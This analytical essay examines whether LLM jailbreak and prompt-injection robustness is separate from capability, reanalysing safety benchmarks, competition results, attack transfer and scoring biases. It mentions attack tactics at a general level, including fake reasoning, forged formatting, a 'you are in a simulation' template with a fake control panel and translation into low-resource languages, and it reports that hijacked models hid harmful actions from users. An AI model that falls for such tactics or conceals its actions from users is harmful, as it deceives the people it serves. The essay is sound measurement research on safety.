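| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
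| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Similarity to reference answers | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Search for set phrases | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Avoiding contextual harm in health requests | Search for set phrases | Contextual harm |

One factor explained 47% of the variance between abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose three, mainly because of an index called CFI, which compares a model's fit with that of a model in which the benchmarks are all unrelated. A perfect fit scores 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. Two factors scored 0.88 and three scored 0.97.

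That 0.97 is less impressive than it sounds, because a three-factor model has 21 adjustable numbers with which to reproduce only 28 correlations between the eight benchmarks. One version of parallel analysis supported three factors, but another supported two. RMSEA, an index of how far a fit departs from the observed correlations, never showed a close fit.

**Refusal strictness** is the clearest of the three. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so these benchmarks measure nearly the same thing. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77), which means that models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often.

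This strong negative correlation suggests that the factor mostly reflects differences in how readily models refuse anything suspicious. If models differed mostly in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, the correlation would be positive, because a model that was good at this would do well on both kinds of test.

Contextual harm is much less clearly a separate dimension. AdvBench and Health-ORSC define it, and the abilities they measure correlate at 0.58. The factor correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness, about as strongly as two ordinary capability benchmarks correlate with each other. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat it as distinct because the two benchmarks that define it don't share the trade-off with over-refusal.

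The factor that groups AdvBench with Health-ORSC may partly reflect the scoring method. They are the only two of the eight benchmarks that rely on a program that searches answers for set phrases, so a model that phrases refusals unusually could get odd scores on both. Their content doesn't obviously explain the grouping, because AdvBench is a list of harmful requests and would seem to belong with HarmBench rather than with a health benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that the factor names summarise which benchmarks go together and are not necessarily validated traits.

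**Truthfulness** has almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01). Its two benchmarks are an odd pair, because one of them, Do-Not-Answer, rewards refusing harmful requests. The abilities they measure correlate at 0.52.

### Two dimensions or three?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted multidimensional IRT models directly to the 134 language models' answers to 5,055 questions, to check whether each benchmark measures a single ability. They repeatedly held out a fifth of the language models and checked how well each IRT model predicted the held-out models' answers.

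| Dimensions | Held-out log-likelihood | Typical probability | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −281,521 | 66.0% | 582,104 |
| 2 | −266,803 | 67.4% | 570,869 |
| 3 | −260,009 | 68.1% | 573,025 |
| 4 | −257,724 | 68.4% | 582,976 |

A log-likelihood closer to zero means better predictions. The third column converts the log-likelihood into the typical probability that the fit gave to a held-out model's actual result on a question. Adding a second dimension improves the log-likelihood by about 14,700, a third by 6,800 and a fourth by only 2,300. BIC is lowest with two dimensions.

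The gains per answer are small because question difficulty and the first dimension account for most of what can be predicted. But over nearly 680,000 answers, even a gain of one percentage point is far too large to be due to chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't cleanly decide between two dimensions and three.

The one-dimensional fit again produced a measure of refusal strictness. The average loadings were 0.92 for HarmBench and 0.90 for SORRY-Bench, but −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard. A single "safety" score computed this way from these eight benchmarks would therefore mostly measure how often a model refuses.

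### Few attacks and no accuracy test

None of this shows whether robustness is separate from accuracy, because the eight benchmarks don't include a standard capability test. They also contain few attacks. Four of the five sets of harmful requests are mostly plain requests, with no attempt to trick the model. None of the benchmarks includes injected commands, typos in ordinary questions or attackers who keep trying.

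The exception is the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB), which tests whether models still refuse harmful requests when the style changes. It belongs to the same factor as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so a model's resistance to restyled requests seems to depend largely on how readily it refuses plain ones. Similarly, Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that most of the difference between jailbreak tests and perturbation tests was present before any jailbreak. Resistance to other attacks, such as a long attempt at persuasion or a string of characters optimised against a particular model, might depend on something else.

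### TruthfulQA as a stand-in for accuracy

TruthfulQA is the closest of the eight to an accuracy test. Its questions are ones that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Ren and colleagues found that scores on its multiple-choice form correlated with general capability at 0.812. Burnell and colleagues found that TruthfulQA had a loading of 1.03 on the reasoning factor, compared with 0.96 for a set of school maths problems.

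If TruthfulQA tracks capability in this panel too, the correlation of 0.01 suggests that how strictly a model refuses is almost unrelated to its accuracy. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't draw this inference, but it is compatible with the weak correlation of −0.182 that Ren and colleagues found between capability and refusing plain harmful requests.

There are good reasons to distrust the inference:

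- **The scoring is different.** The models wrote their own answers, and a program called BLEURT-20 compared these with reference answers. This may reward familiar phrasing as well as truth. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers again from the same models, a typical model got a different verdict on 25% of the TruthfulQA questions, compared with 2.8% on Do-Not-Answer.
- **Written answers may test something else.** Maimon and colleagues found that the written form of TruthfulQA goes with instruction following, while tests of expert knowledge belong to other factors.
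- **The factor is half refusal.** Do-Not-Answer helps to define it, so 0.01 is not the correlation between TruthfulQA and refusal.

Abilities on TruthfulQA and AHB correlate at −0.56. If we took TruthfulQA as a measure of accuracy and AHB as a measure of jailbreak robustness, we would conclude that more accurate models are clearly less robust. Using a different correlation from the same data, we would conclude that accuracy and robustness are unrelated. I wouldn't use either number as an estimate of the correlation between the two.

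### Do attacks agree on which models are robust?

Robustness may itself have more than one dimension. If robustness to a given kind of attack is a single dimension, then each attack of that kind has a strength, each model has a level of robustness, and the difference between the two determines how often the attack succeeds.

This gives a testable prediction about whether an attack that worked on one model will work on another. Suppose three models have robustness 3, 1 and −1. Under the one-ability formula with a discrimination of 1.5, an attack of strength 3 succeeds against the most robust model half the time, while an attack of strength 0 almost never does.

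| Attack | Robust model (3) | Middling model (1) | Weak model (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (3) | 50% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| Weak (0) | 1% | 18% | 82% |

If robustness is a single dimension, attacks that beat robust models should work on almost all models, while most attacks that beat weak models should fail on more robust ones. If robustness were several unrelated traits, we would not see this asymmetry, because an attack that beat one model would exploit a weakness of that model and we would learn little about the others.

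Dziemian and colleagues ran this kind of test with prompt injections from their 2026 competition. They took 2,679 successful attacks and tried them again on all 13 models from the competition, plus two more. The results show the asymmetry:

- The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model.
- Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 worked more than 10% of the time on every other model except Opus 4.5, where only 1% to 5% worked.
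- Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models, but only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

Some attacks also generalized. One participant used a template to tell the model that it was inside a simulation and present a fake control panel. With minimal changes, the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This suggests that models from different developers share some weaknesses.

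Under the formula, an attack strong enough to beat Opus 4.5 should almost always beat a weak model, but even the most susceptible model resisted about a fifth of these attacks. Some of this resistance is due to chance or tailoring. Many attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model the attacks had beaten, and participants had adjusted their wording to that model. The sample includes only 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5, so each percentage is also uncertain by several points.

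Dziemian and colleagues point out a bias in the other direction. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, so the collection contains many attacks already shaped to work on many models. This would make transfer look easier than it is. The bias doesn't readily explain why attacks transferred so much better from robust models to weak ones than the other way round.

The models ranked in mostly the same order in the competition and in the repeated attacks. The one notable change was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked last in the competition but not in the repeated attacks. Those attacks worked on it 45% of the time, less often than on Qwen3 VL (53%) or Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%).

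The competition also gives some evidence that taking a harmful action under attack and hiding it from the user are at least partly separate weaknesses. Nova 2 Lite was more robust overall than Nova 1 Premier, but once an attack had made it take the harmful action, it was more likely to hide this from the user (37.8% of the time, compared with 33.2%).

The tactics that worked best also varied. Only one was among the top three in more than one of the three settings (using tools, writing code and operating a computer). Fake reasoning, which the attacker writes to look like the model's own thoughts, was among the best tactics against GPT, Claude and open models. Forged formatting worked comparatively well against GPT and Claude, while open models were vulnerable to other tactics. Still, these differences seem to be variations around a common order, so a single dimension is a decent first approximation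 for prompt injection.

### Where the order of models changes

One kind of attack may simply be easier to resist than another, so what counts is again whether the models change places.

Fitted models sometimes find a separate robustness dimension when the language changes. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) tested four language models with 363 jailbreak scenarios, each in English and Mexican Spanish, with and without an image. Native speakers rated how harmful the answers were, and any rating above "not at all harmful" counted as a success for the attacker.

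| Model | English, text | English, image | Spanish, text | Spanish, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 18.6% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 31.9% | 36.4% | 34.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 45.5% | 33.3% | 30.7% |

Pixtral Large was the most vulnerable in English, but Qwen Omni was the most vulnerable in Spanish. Claude and GPT-5 also swapped ranks on Spanish prompts without an image, though the gap was less than two points. Different people rated the two languages, but stricter or more lenient raters would tend to move all four models in the same direction, so the change of raters can't easily explain why Pixtral improved so much while Qwen got worse.

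Ford and colleagues stress the reversal, which would matter to anyone deploying one of these models in Mexico. But I also see a good deal of agreement in the table, where Claude and GPT-5 were more robust than the other two models in all four columns. Attack success rates for English and Spanish text correlate at about 0.78 across the four models. That is far too few models for a reliable correlation, but the figures look more like one dimension with exceptions than two unrelated ones.

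Adding an image made little difference to most of these models. It had made more difference to their predecessors, which had faced the same scenarios in English. Adding an image lowered the share of successful attacks from 30.1% to 8.4% for GPT-4o but raised it from 31.9% to 45.4% for Qwen VL Plus. Yet the four predecessors ranked in the same order with or without an image, with Claude the most robust and Pixtral the least.

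The subject of the request can matter far more. Davies's team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes to jailbreak the same model for other kinds of harm. By itself, this gap doesn't show that robustness has many dimensions, though people who say so often have this sort of evidence in mind. If every developer guarded biology most heavily, biological requests would just be the hardest questions on a one-dimensional test.

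The dimensions would be separate only if some models were relatively strong on biology and others relatively strong elsewhere. This seems likely, because Davies attributes the difference between subjects to targeted work by developers, and they don't all do the same amount. Davies says the latest models from different developers took the team from about 30 minutes to about five hours. But Davies doesn't break these times down by both developer and subject in the talk, so we can't tell from it whether the models rank differently across subjects.

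The evidence for a difference by subject is better within HarmBench, where Stewart and colleagues found that how often models refuse to reproduce copyrighted text correlates only moderately with how often they refuse other harmful requests. Both rates come from the same models, so the result does reflect differences in how the models rank on each kind of request. However, the comparison uses plain requests rather than attacks, and it may partly reflect what each model has memorised.

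So there is fair evidence that models rank in roughly the same order across prompt injection tests, and a little evidence that they do across jailbreak tests. For altered questions, the evidence is against a common order. In the agent tests by Xu and colleagues, the share of its score that a model kept on one benchmark had almost no relation to the share it kept on the other.

None of these studies shows whether the same models resist all three kinds of attack. To find out, researchers would have to run altered questions, jailbreaks and prompt injections on one panel of models and correlate the results. Until they do, calling "adversarial robustness" a single dimension is an assumption.

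### The missing joint fit

Stanford AIMS Lab already treats attacks like ordinary test questions, so a researcher can fit both together by adding columns to the grid of results and applying the existing two-ability formula.

Choosing the columns is the hard part. The grid would need ordinary questions, altered questions, plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, and harmless requests that look harmful, to detect over-refusal. Without the plain harmful requests, nobody could distinguish robustness to jailbreaks from a general tendency to refuse.

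It would also be better to use one set of questions in their original form and a different set with alterations. If a model is given the garden problem both with and without typos, its two answers will agree partly because of whether it can do that problem. This agreement could falsely appear in the fit as a strong link between accuracy and robustness.

Attacks are harder to fit than exam questions because a fit needs every model to face the same items, while skilled attackers adapt to the model they are attacking. Researchers can replay old attacks, as both Gray Swan competitions did, but each replayed attack is better suited to some models than others. A robustness dimension fitted to such data would describe resistance to that collection of attacks, which may differ from resistance to a determined person.

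A rougher version of the test would take much less work. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have released their data, and many of the models in it probably have public scores on capability benchmarks. Researchers could correlate those scores with refusal strictness, and with AHB alone. This would replace the guesswork about TruthfulQA with a real measure of accuracy, but it would still cover only restyled and plain requests.

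The panel of 134 models is large enough to give an informative answer. If the observed correlation were 0.30, the 95% interval would run from about 0.14 to 0.45, which excludes both zero and 0.675, the typical correlation between two capability benchmarks. None of the three competition and benchmark results near 0.3 could exclude both. Many of the 134 models are closely related, so the true interval would be wider. If they were equivalent to 50 independent models, it would run from about 0.02 to 0.53, which is still below 0.675.

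Spagliardi and colleagues may have the data for another partial test. Their six safety benchmarks include WMDP, which has multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They count a correct answer as unsafe, but it still measures knowledge, so reversing the scores would give a narrow accuracy test. They also have HarmBench results. However, they fitted each benchmark separately, which gives no correlation between abilities, and they have WMDP results for only 29 models.

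## Could the low correlations be an artefact of measurement?

The low correlations could partly be an artefact of measurement. The correlations of about 0.3 between capability and robustness to jailbreaks and prompt injections come from small panels, imperfect tests and scoring rules that differ between studies. Some of these problems make a real relationship look weaker than it is, while others can create a false relationship or reverse the direction of a real one.

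### Too few models

A correlation from 16 models can easily be far from the one that holds for language models generally. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. Because a correlation r can't exceed 1, they first convert it to a scale without limits:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

On this scale the standard error is about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. For prompt injection, Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 in INFUSE, with the sign reversed so that a positive number means more capable models are more robust. With 16 models, z is 0.288 and its standard error is 0.277. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back to a correlation gives a 95% interval from about −0.25 to 0.68. The true correlation could be slightly negative, or as strong as the 0.675 typical of two capability benchmarks.

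The interval shrinks slowly as the panel grows:

| Independent models | 95% interval around a correlation of 0.30 |
|---|---|
| 16 | −0.23 to 0.69 |
| 44 | 0.00 to 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.11 to 0.47 |
| 320 | 0.20 to 0.40 |

Ruling out a correlation of zero takes about 44 models, and estimating the correlation to within 0.1 takes about 320. Even the safety panel of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, with 134 models, has less than half the 320 needed for that precision.

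Pooling the studies helps a little. If we treat the two Gray Swan competitions and INFUSE as three estimates of one correlation and weight them by size, the pooled correlation is 0.30, with an interval from about zero to 0.55, which would exclude 0.675. But the three studies used different attacks, so their correlations may not measure the same thing. They also aren't fully independent, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was in both the 2026 competition and INFUSE. And pooling doesn't correct errors that all three studies share.

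### Noisy scores

The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between test-takers. The rest is noise, which pulls correlations towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

Statisticians correct for attenuation, the weakening of a correlation by measurement error, by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the capability scores had a reliability of 0.9 and the robustness scores 0.6, the observed 0.28 would become 0.28 / √0.54, or about 0.38. The interval would widen too, to between −0.34 and 0.93, so the correction raises the estimate without making it more certain.

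Measurement noise alone is unlikely to be hiding a strong relationship. For a true correlation of 0.675 to be measured as 0.28, the reliability of the robustness scores would have to be about 0.19, so about four-fifths of the variance in scores between models would be noise.

The INFUSE scores are much better than that, at least in how little they depend on luck in individual runs. A typical model went through about 1,600 attacked runs. At a 20% success rate, that gives a standard error of 1 percentage point if the runs are independent. The runs aren't quite independent, because many share a task and some tasks were far easier to attack than others. In simulations with clustered questions, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) found that ignoring the clusters made standard errors too small by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1 on average, and it cites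 factors of up to 3 in real benchmarks. Even a standard error of 3 points is small compared with the 9.7-point standard deviation of success rates across the INFUSE models, and it implies a reliability of about 0.9.

Capability scores can be noisier than robustness scores. INFUSE measured ordinary performance on only 40 tasks, so the score of a model that passes 35% of them has a standard error of up to 7.5 points. That suggests the capability scores have a reliability of about 0.8.

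These figures apply only if the tasks, attacks and surrounding software stay the same. A different setup could change the ranking of models, which would be a more serious kind of unreliability. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated successful attacks in Claude Code, 28% worked again on Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 19% on GPT-4o-mini, although GPT-4o-mini had been about five times as vulnerable to these attacks in the original software. The Claude figure is weak evidence because it comes from only 25 attacks. A reliability of 0.6 would be plausible as a measure of how well one robustness test predicts another that uses different attacks and software.

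### Models that are too similar

Height correlates with skill at basketball in the general population, but much less among professional players, who are nearly all tall. The same thing happens when a panel contains only strong language models. If r is the correlation in a wide panel and u is the spread of capability in a narrower panel divided by its spread in the wide one, the narrower panel will show:

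r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A correlation of 0.675 falls to 0.42 if the models' spread in capability is halved, and to 0.29 if it is cut to a third. So a relationship as strong as that between two capability benchmarks could produce correlations as low as those in the competitions, just because the competitions tested mostly leading models. The formula behind these figures assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter everywhere, which is only roughly true here.

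However, range restriction doesn't easily explain the whole gap between the competitions and the tests in which language models did the attacking. In those tests, capability explained 83% of the variation, a correlation of 0.91. For range restriction alone to reduce that to 0.30, the spread in capability in the competition panels would have to be about a seventh of the spread in the tests.

A narrow range is not a fault for someone choosing between this year's leading models, who needs to know the correlation among those models. But finding out whether capability and robustness are separate in language models in general requires the wide panel.

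The published INFUSE correlation omits GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, but this makes little difference. The correlation between tasks passed and attack success is 0.05 across the 15 plotted models that also did the tasks without attacks, and 0.03 across all 18.

Robustness scores can also have too little range. When nearly all attacks fail, every model's attack success rate is close to zero and the differences between robust models almost vanish, which is called a floor effect. In the 2026 competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were half a point apart (0.5% and 1.0%), while Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 3.7 points apart (4.8% and 8.5%). The Opus–Sonnet gap is slightly larger on the logit scale used in item response theory (0.70 against 0.61), but it has little effect on an ordinary correlation of the percentages.

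In a smaller test, a floor effect also adds noise. If two models have true attack success rates of 0.5% and 1%, and each faces 200 attacks, we would expect one success against the first and two against the second. But there is about a 39% chance that the less robust model appears at least as robust as the other. The competition avoided this by collecting about 12,000 attempts against Opus alone.

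### Several models from one developer

The formula for the confidence interval assumes that the models are independent. Two models from one developer often share training data and safety methods, so the second adds less information than a model from another developer would. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual accuracy, accounts for this by giving each model family its own baseline and its own rate of improvement with size. According to the paper, leaving out these terms makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

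Roughly, n models are worth this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (m − 1)·s_c·s_r)

Here m is the size of the family that a typical model belongs to, and s_c and s_r measure how alike family members are in capability and robustness, from 0 (no more alike than models from different families) to 1 (identical). The 2026 competition had three Claude models, two GPT models, two Nova models and six others, so m is about 1.8. If both similarities were 0.9, the 13 models would give about as much information as eight independent ones, and the interval around the competition's correlation of 0.31 would run from −0.51 to 0.83 instead of from −0.29 to 0.74.

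In INFUSE, models within a family differ much more. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.4 count as one family, and attack success rates for Gemini models range from 17.6% to 41.9%. Both within-family similarities are about 0.2, so the 18 models with clean runs provide about as much information as 17 independent models.

Differences between model families can also reverse a correlation. For example, one developer's three models might score 60%, 70% and 80% on an exam and resist 90%, 92% and 94% of attacks, while a less careful developer's models score 70%, 80% and 90% but resist only 60%, 62% and 64%. Within each family, the more capable model is always more robust, but the correlation across all six models is −0.43.

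Pooling results from different models can reverse a correlation that holds within each one. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) examined whether the similarity of two languages inside a multilingual model predicts how well skills carry over from one to the other. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.60 within each of the three models, but −0.18 across all 396 results, because the model with the highest similarity scores was the least accurate overall.

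INFUSE shows signs of the same pattern. Nguyen and colleagues don't split their results this way, but the correlations between the share of clean tasks passed and the success rate of attacks can be calculated from their table. Between families, the correlation is −0.47, so the more capable families were harder to hijack. Within families it is 0.37, so the more capable members tended to be easier to hijack. The two nearly cancel out, which leaves an overall correlation of 0.03. Neither is statistically significant, and the within-family figure drops to 0.20 without one Gemini model. In the 2026 competition, the few comparisons within families pointed the other way. Still, two opposite trends can produce an overall correlation near zero.

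### Two ways of scoring the same runs

The two INFUSE success rates, one from a language-model judge and one from automatic checks for completed harmful actions, disagree about which of these models is more vulnerable:

| Model | Clean tasks passed | Attack success, judge | Attack success, completed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 29.9% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |

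The small Llama model was hijacked slightly more often than GPT-5 according to the judge, but far less often according to the checks for completed actions.

The same difference shows up across the whole panel, with or without the two most questionable models. The next table gives each measure's correlation with clean tasks passed. We calculated these correlations from the published results; Nguyen and colleagues do not report them. A positive number means that more capable models were *easier* to attack.

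| Models included | Judge | Completed actions |
|---|---|---|
| All 18 with clean runs | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Without Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Without Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | −0.21 | 0.44 |
| Without either | −0.08 | 0.51 |

Sonnet 4.6 is a doubtful case because of its spending limit, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is an outlier, with the highest attack success on both measures. The correlation for the judge stays small but changes sign depending on which of these two models is included, while the correlation for completed actions stays near 0.5. With all 18 models, the intervals are −0.44 to 0.49 for the judge and 0.09 to 0.80 for completed actions.

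The two scorers agree fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84 across the 18 models, which suggests that neither is simply bad. They differ because the rate of completed actions depends on how good a model is at completing tasks as well as how often it falls for an attack, much as a score on altered questions depends partly on accuracy. A weighted sum of a model's judged success rate and its share of clean tasks passed, with fixed weights, accounts for about 96% of the variation in completed actions.

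The individual disagreements mostly fit this explanation. The two scorers disagreed on 10.8% of all runs, including those with defences. In about three-quarters of these cases, the judge flagged a hijacking but the checks found no completed action. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the disagreements and found that when only the judge flagged a run, the agent had usually begun to follow the attacker's instruction but not finished. When only the checks flagged a run, the agent had usually done something harmless that happened to match the attack.

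The judge's verdict is therefore the better measure for testing whether robustness is separate from accuracy, as long as the judge is accurate. Nguyen and colleagues measured its agreement with human annotators using kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The single judge scored 0.53, while a majority vote of three judges from different developers scored 0.92. The sample deliberately included many hard cases, so the single judge probably does better on ordinary ones. The choice of judge also had little effect on the models' ranking. When the three judges scored the same 2,996 runs, their rankings of the models correlated at 0.92 or higher.

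### One attempt or many

An attack success rate depends on how many attempts count as one attack. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, at least one of 90 will work about 60% of the time. In an earlier study that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, a new jailbreak had a success rate of 89%, against 31% for an established one. But the new jailbreak was judged on the best of 392 responses to each request, and the established one on a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition without any jailbreak on Llama 2 7B, one of the safest models in another comparison. They sent it 160 plain requests 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a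 success.

Repeated attempts raise some models' compliance rates more than others. Suppose model A always complies with 10 of 100 harmful requests and never with the rest, while model B has a 2% chance of complying with each request on each attempt. On a single attempt, A looks worse, at 10% against 2%. After 100 attempts per request, A is still at 10%, but B is at 87%. Which model is more robust therefore depends on how many attempts the attacker makes.

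*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a forecast. It assumes that the chance of success varies between requests according to a flexible curve called a beta distribution. Under this assumption, after many attempts, the share of requests that remain unbroken shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of attempts and α depends on how many requests almost never succeed. If α is 0.4, ten times as many attempts cut the unbroken share to 40% of what it was. The method used 100 attempts per request to predict success rates after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler calculation.

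Their results also show that which of two models is more robust can depend on the attack. The table gives attack success rates after 1,000 attempts per request, as scored by one of their two judges.

| Attack | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Generated suffixes (ADV-LLM) | 72.2% | 99.3% |
| Random changes to letters | 88.6% | 88.0% |
| Rewritten prompts (Jailbreak-R1) | 98.4% | 92.7% |

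GPT-4.1 mini resists the generated suffixes much better, but Llama resists the rewritten prompts better. The suffix generator was trained on a close relative of the Llama model, which probably explains why its suffixes succeed against Llama. For the random changes, the comparison depends on the judge. With the other judge, Llama was clearly more vulnerable, at 97.6% against 92.6% for GPT-4.1 mini.

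The studies behind the correlations of about 0.3 also count attempts differently. Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by all attempts, including those that participants never submitted for judging, which gives an overall success rate of 3.2%. Dividing by submissions alone would give 12.8%. INFUSE ran each attack once per task and reports 19.6%, but this higher figure doesn't show that its attacks were stronger. Models within one study can still be compared fairly if the same counting rule applies to all of them, but a correlation based on single attempts can differ from one based on many.

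### Judges that treat models differently

A judge makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some real successes, and it flags some harmless answers as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result:

measured rate = (share of real successes caught) × α + (share of failures wrongly flagged) × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate. If both error rates are the same for every model, the measured rate is the true rate scaled and shifted by constants. The published percentages would then be wrong, but their correlation with capability would be unchanged, apart from added noise.

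Comparisons between models become unreliable when the judge's error rates differ between them. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This would happen if the judge caught 76% of real successes and wrongly flagged 16% of failures for the first model, but caught 90% and wrongly flagged 30% for the second. Stanford AIMS Lab compares this to an exam question that works differently for two groups of students.

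Judging errors that vary with model capability could create a correlation between capability and robustness where none exists. Suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time against every model, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of failed attacks as successes. If it detects 90% of real successes against weak models but only 60% against strong ones, perhaps because strong models' answers are subtler, the measured success rates would be 22% and 16%, and strong models would look more robust than weak ones even though they are equally robust.

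Some evidence suggests that judges treat models differently. An earlier study cited by Chouldechova and colleagues found that judges often mistook a safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. In INFUSE, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, was 2.4 points more lenient towards GPT models than the other two judges were. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four specialised judges with 6,642 human labels of answers from four open models. The judges' accuracy was often close to chance and varied with the model and the attack, and answers from smaller models were slightly harder to judge. However, people labelled only answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. This excluded the many obvious refusals, which are easy to classify, so these judges would do better on a full set of answers.

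The choice of judge can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reports success rates from 6% to 88% for one attack, depending on which language model was the judge. Part of that range arises because the judge also guided the attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), a separate team from the one behind INFUSE, translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A program that looks for phrases of refusal counted the attack as successful 96% of the time, while a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing counted it as successful 2.7% of the time. The team read the 50 final answers from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

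These reversals mostly affect the ranking of attacks. A correlation with capability depends on the ranking of models, which seems to be more stable. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested three models with eight attacks and three scoring methods. On individual attacks, the ranking of models could change completely with the scoring method. Under PAIR, an automated attack, one method rated Llama 2 the most vulnerable, at 60%, and another rated it the least vulnerable, at 8%. But averaged over the eight attacks, all three methods ranked Llama 2 first for robustness, Qwen3 second and Vicuna last. Three models is a very small sample, though the high agreement between the INFUSE judges also suggests that model rankings are more stable.

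### Which way the errors push

Noisy scores, a narrow range of models and floor effects normally pull correlations towards zero, and together they could lower them substantially. Two capability benchmarks that correlate at 0.675, each with a reliability of 0.9, have a true correlation of 0.75. If robustness were just as closely related to capability, testing models with half the usual spread of capability would lower the correlation to 0.49. Reliabilities of 0.9 for capability and 0.6 for robustness would lower it further, to 0.36, which is close to what the two competitions and INFUSE found. The halved spread and the 0.6 are assumptions, so the calculation shows only that these studies can't rule out a strong true relationship.

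A correlation can move in either direction because of chance in a small panel of models, the mix of developers, the number of attempts, the definition of success or uneven judging. These are the more likely explanations when studies disagree about the sign. Noise and a narrow range of scores weaken a positive correlation but don't normally make it negative, so they can't explain why Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable chat models tended to be less robust to jailbreaks.

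## Can robustness be changed without changing accuracy?

Robustness can largely be changed without changing accuracy. In 2026 OpenAI gave one of its models extra training that cut human attackers' success rate by two-thirds, while the model's scores on science and maths exams barely changed. Other training methods have made models much worse at maths, but the loss seems to depend more on the method than on any general law.

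Comparing a model with a retrained copy gives better evidence about causes than correlations across released models do, because the model and its copy are nearly identical apart from the retraining, while released models differ in size, age, developer and safety training. If the copy is more robust but equally accurate, the retraining affected robustness without affecting accuracy. If some other change affects only accuracy, then robustness and accuracy each have at least one separate cause, though they may share others.

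### An example where accuracy and robustness must conflict

A well-known argument that robustness costs accuracy comes from research on image classifiers. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe an imaginary task in which a classifier has to guess a label, +1 or −1, from two kinds of evidence:

- **One reliable feature** equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise. They use p = 0.95 as an example.
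- **Many weak features** each vary randomly around a tiny number η when the label is +1, and around −η when it is −1. Their standard deviation is 1.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise, leaving a standard deviation of 0.01, so the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely mostly on the weak features.

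Now an attacker can shift every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. That shift is far too small to flip the reliable feature, which is always 1 or −1. But it moves the centre of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, or the other way round, so their average points to the wrong label 99.9% of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that in this task, any classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − δ on unaltered examples has an accuracy under attack of at most:

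δ × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier's accuracy under attack is at most 19δ, where δ is its error rate without an attack. A classifier that is 99% accurate without an attack can therefore be at most 19% accurate under attack.

Out of 1,000 examples, the 99% accurate classifier gets 10 wrong before the attack. In 50 of the examples, the reliable feature is wrong and only the weak features favour the right label. The attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label, so in the other 950 examples the reliable feature is right but the weak features are misleading.

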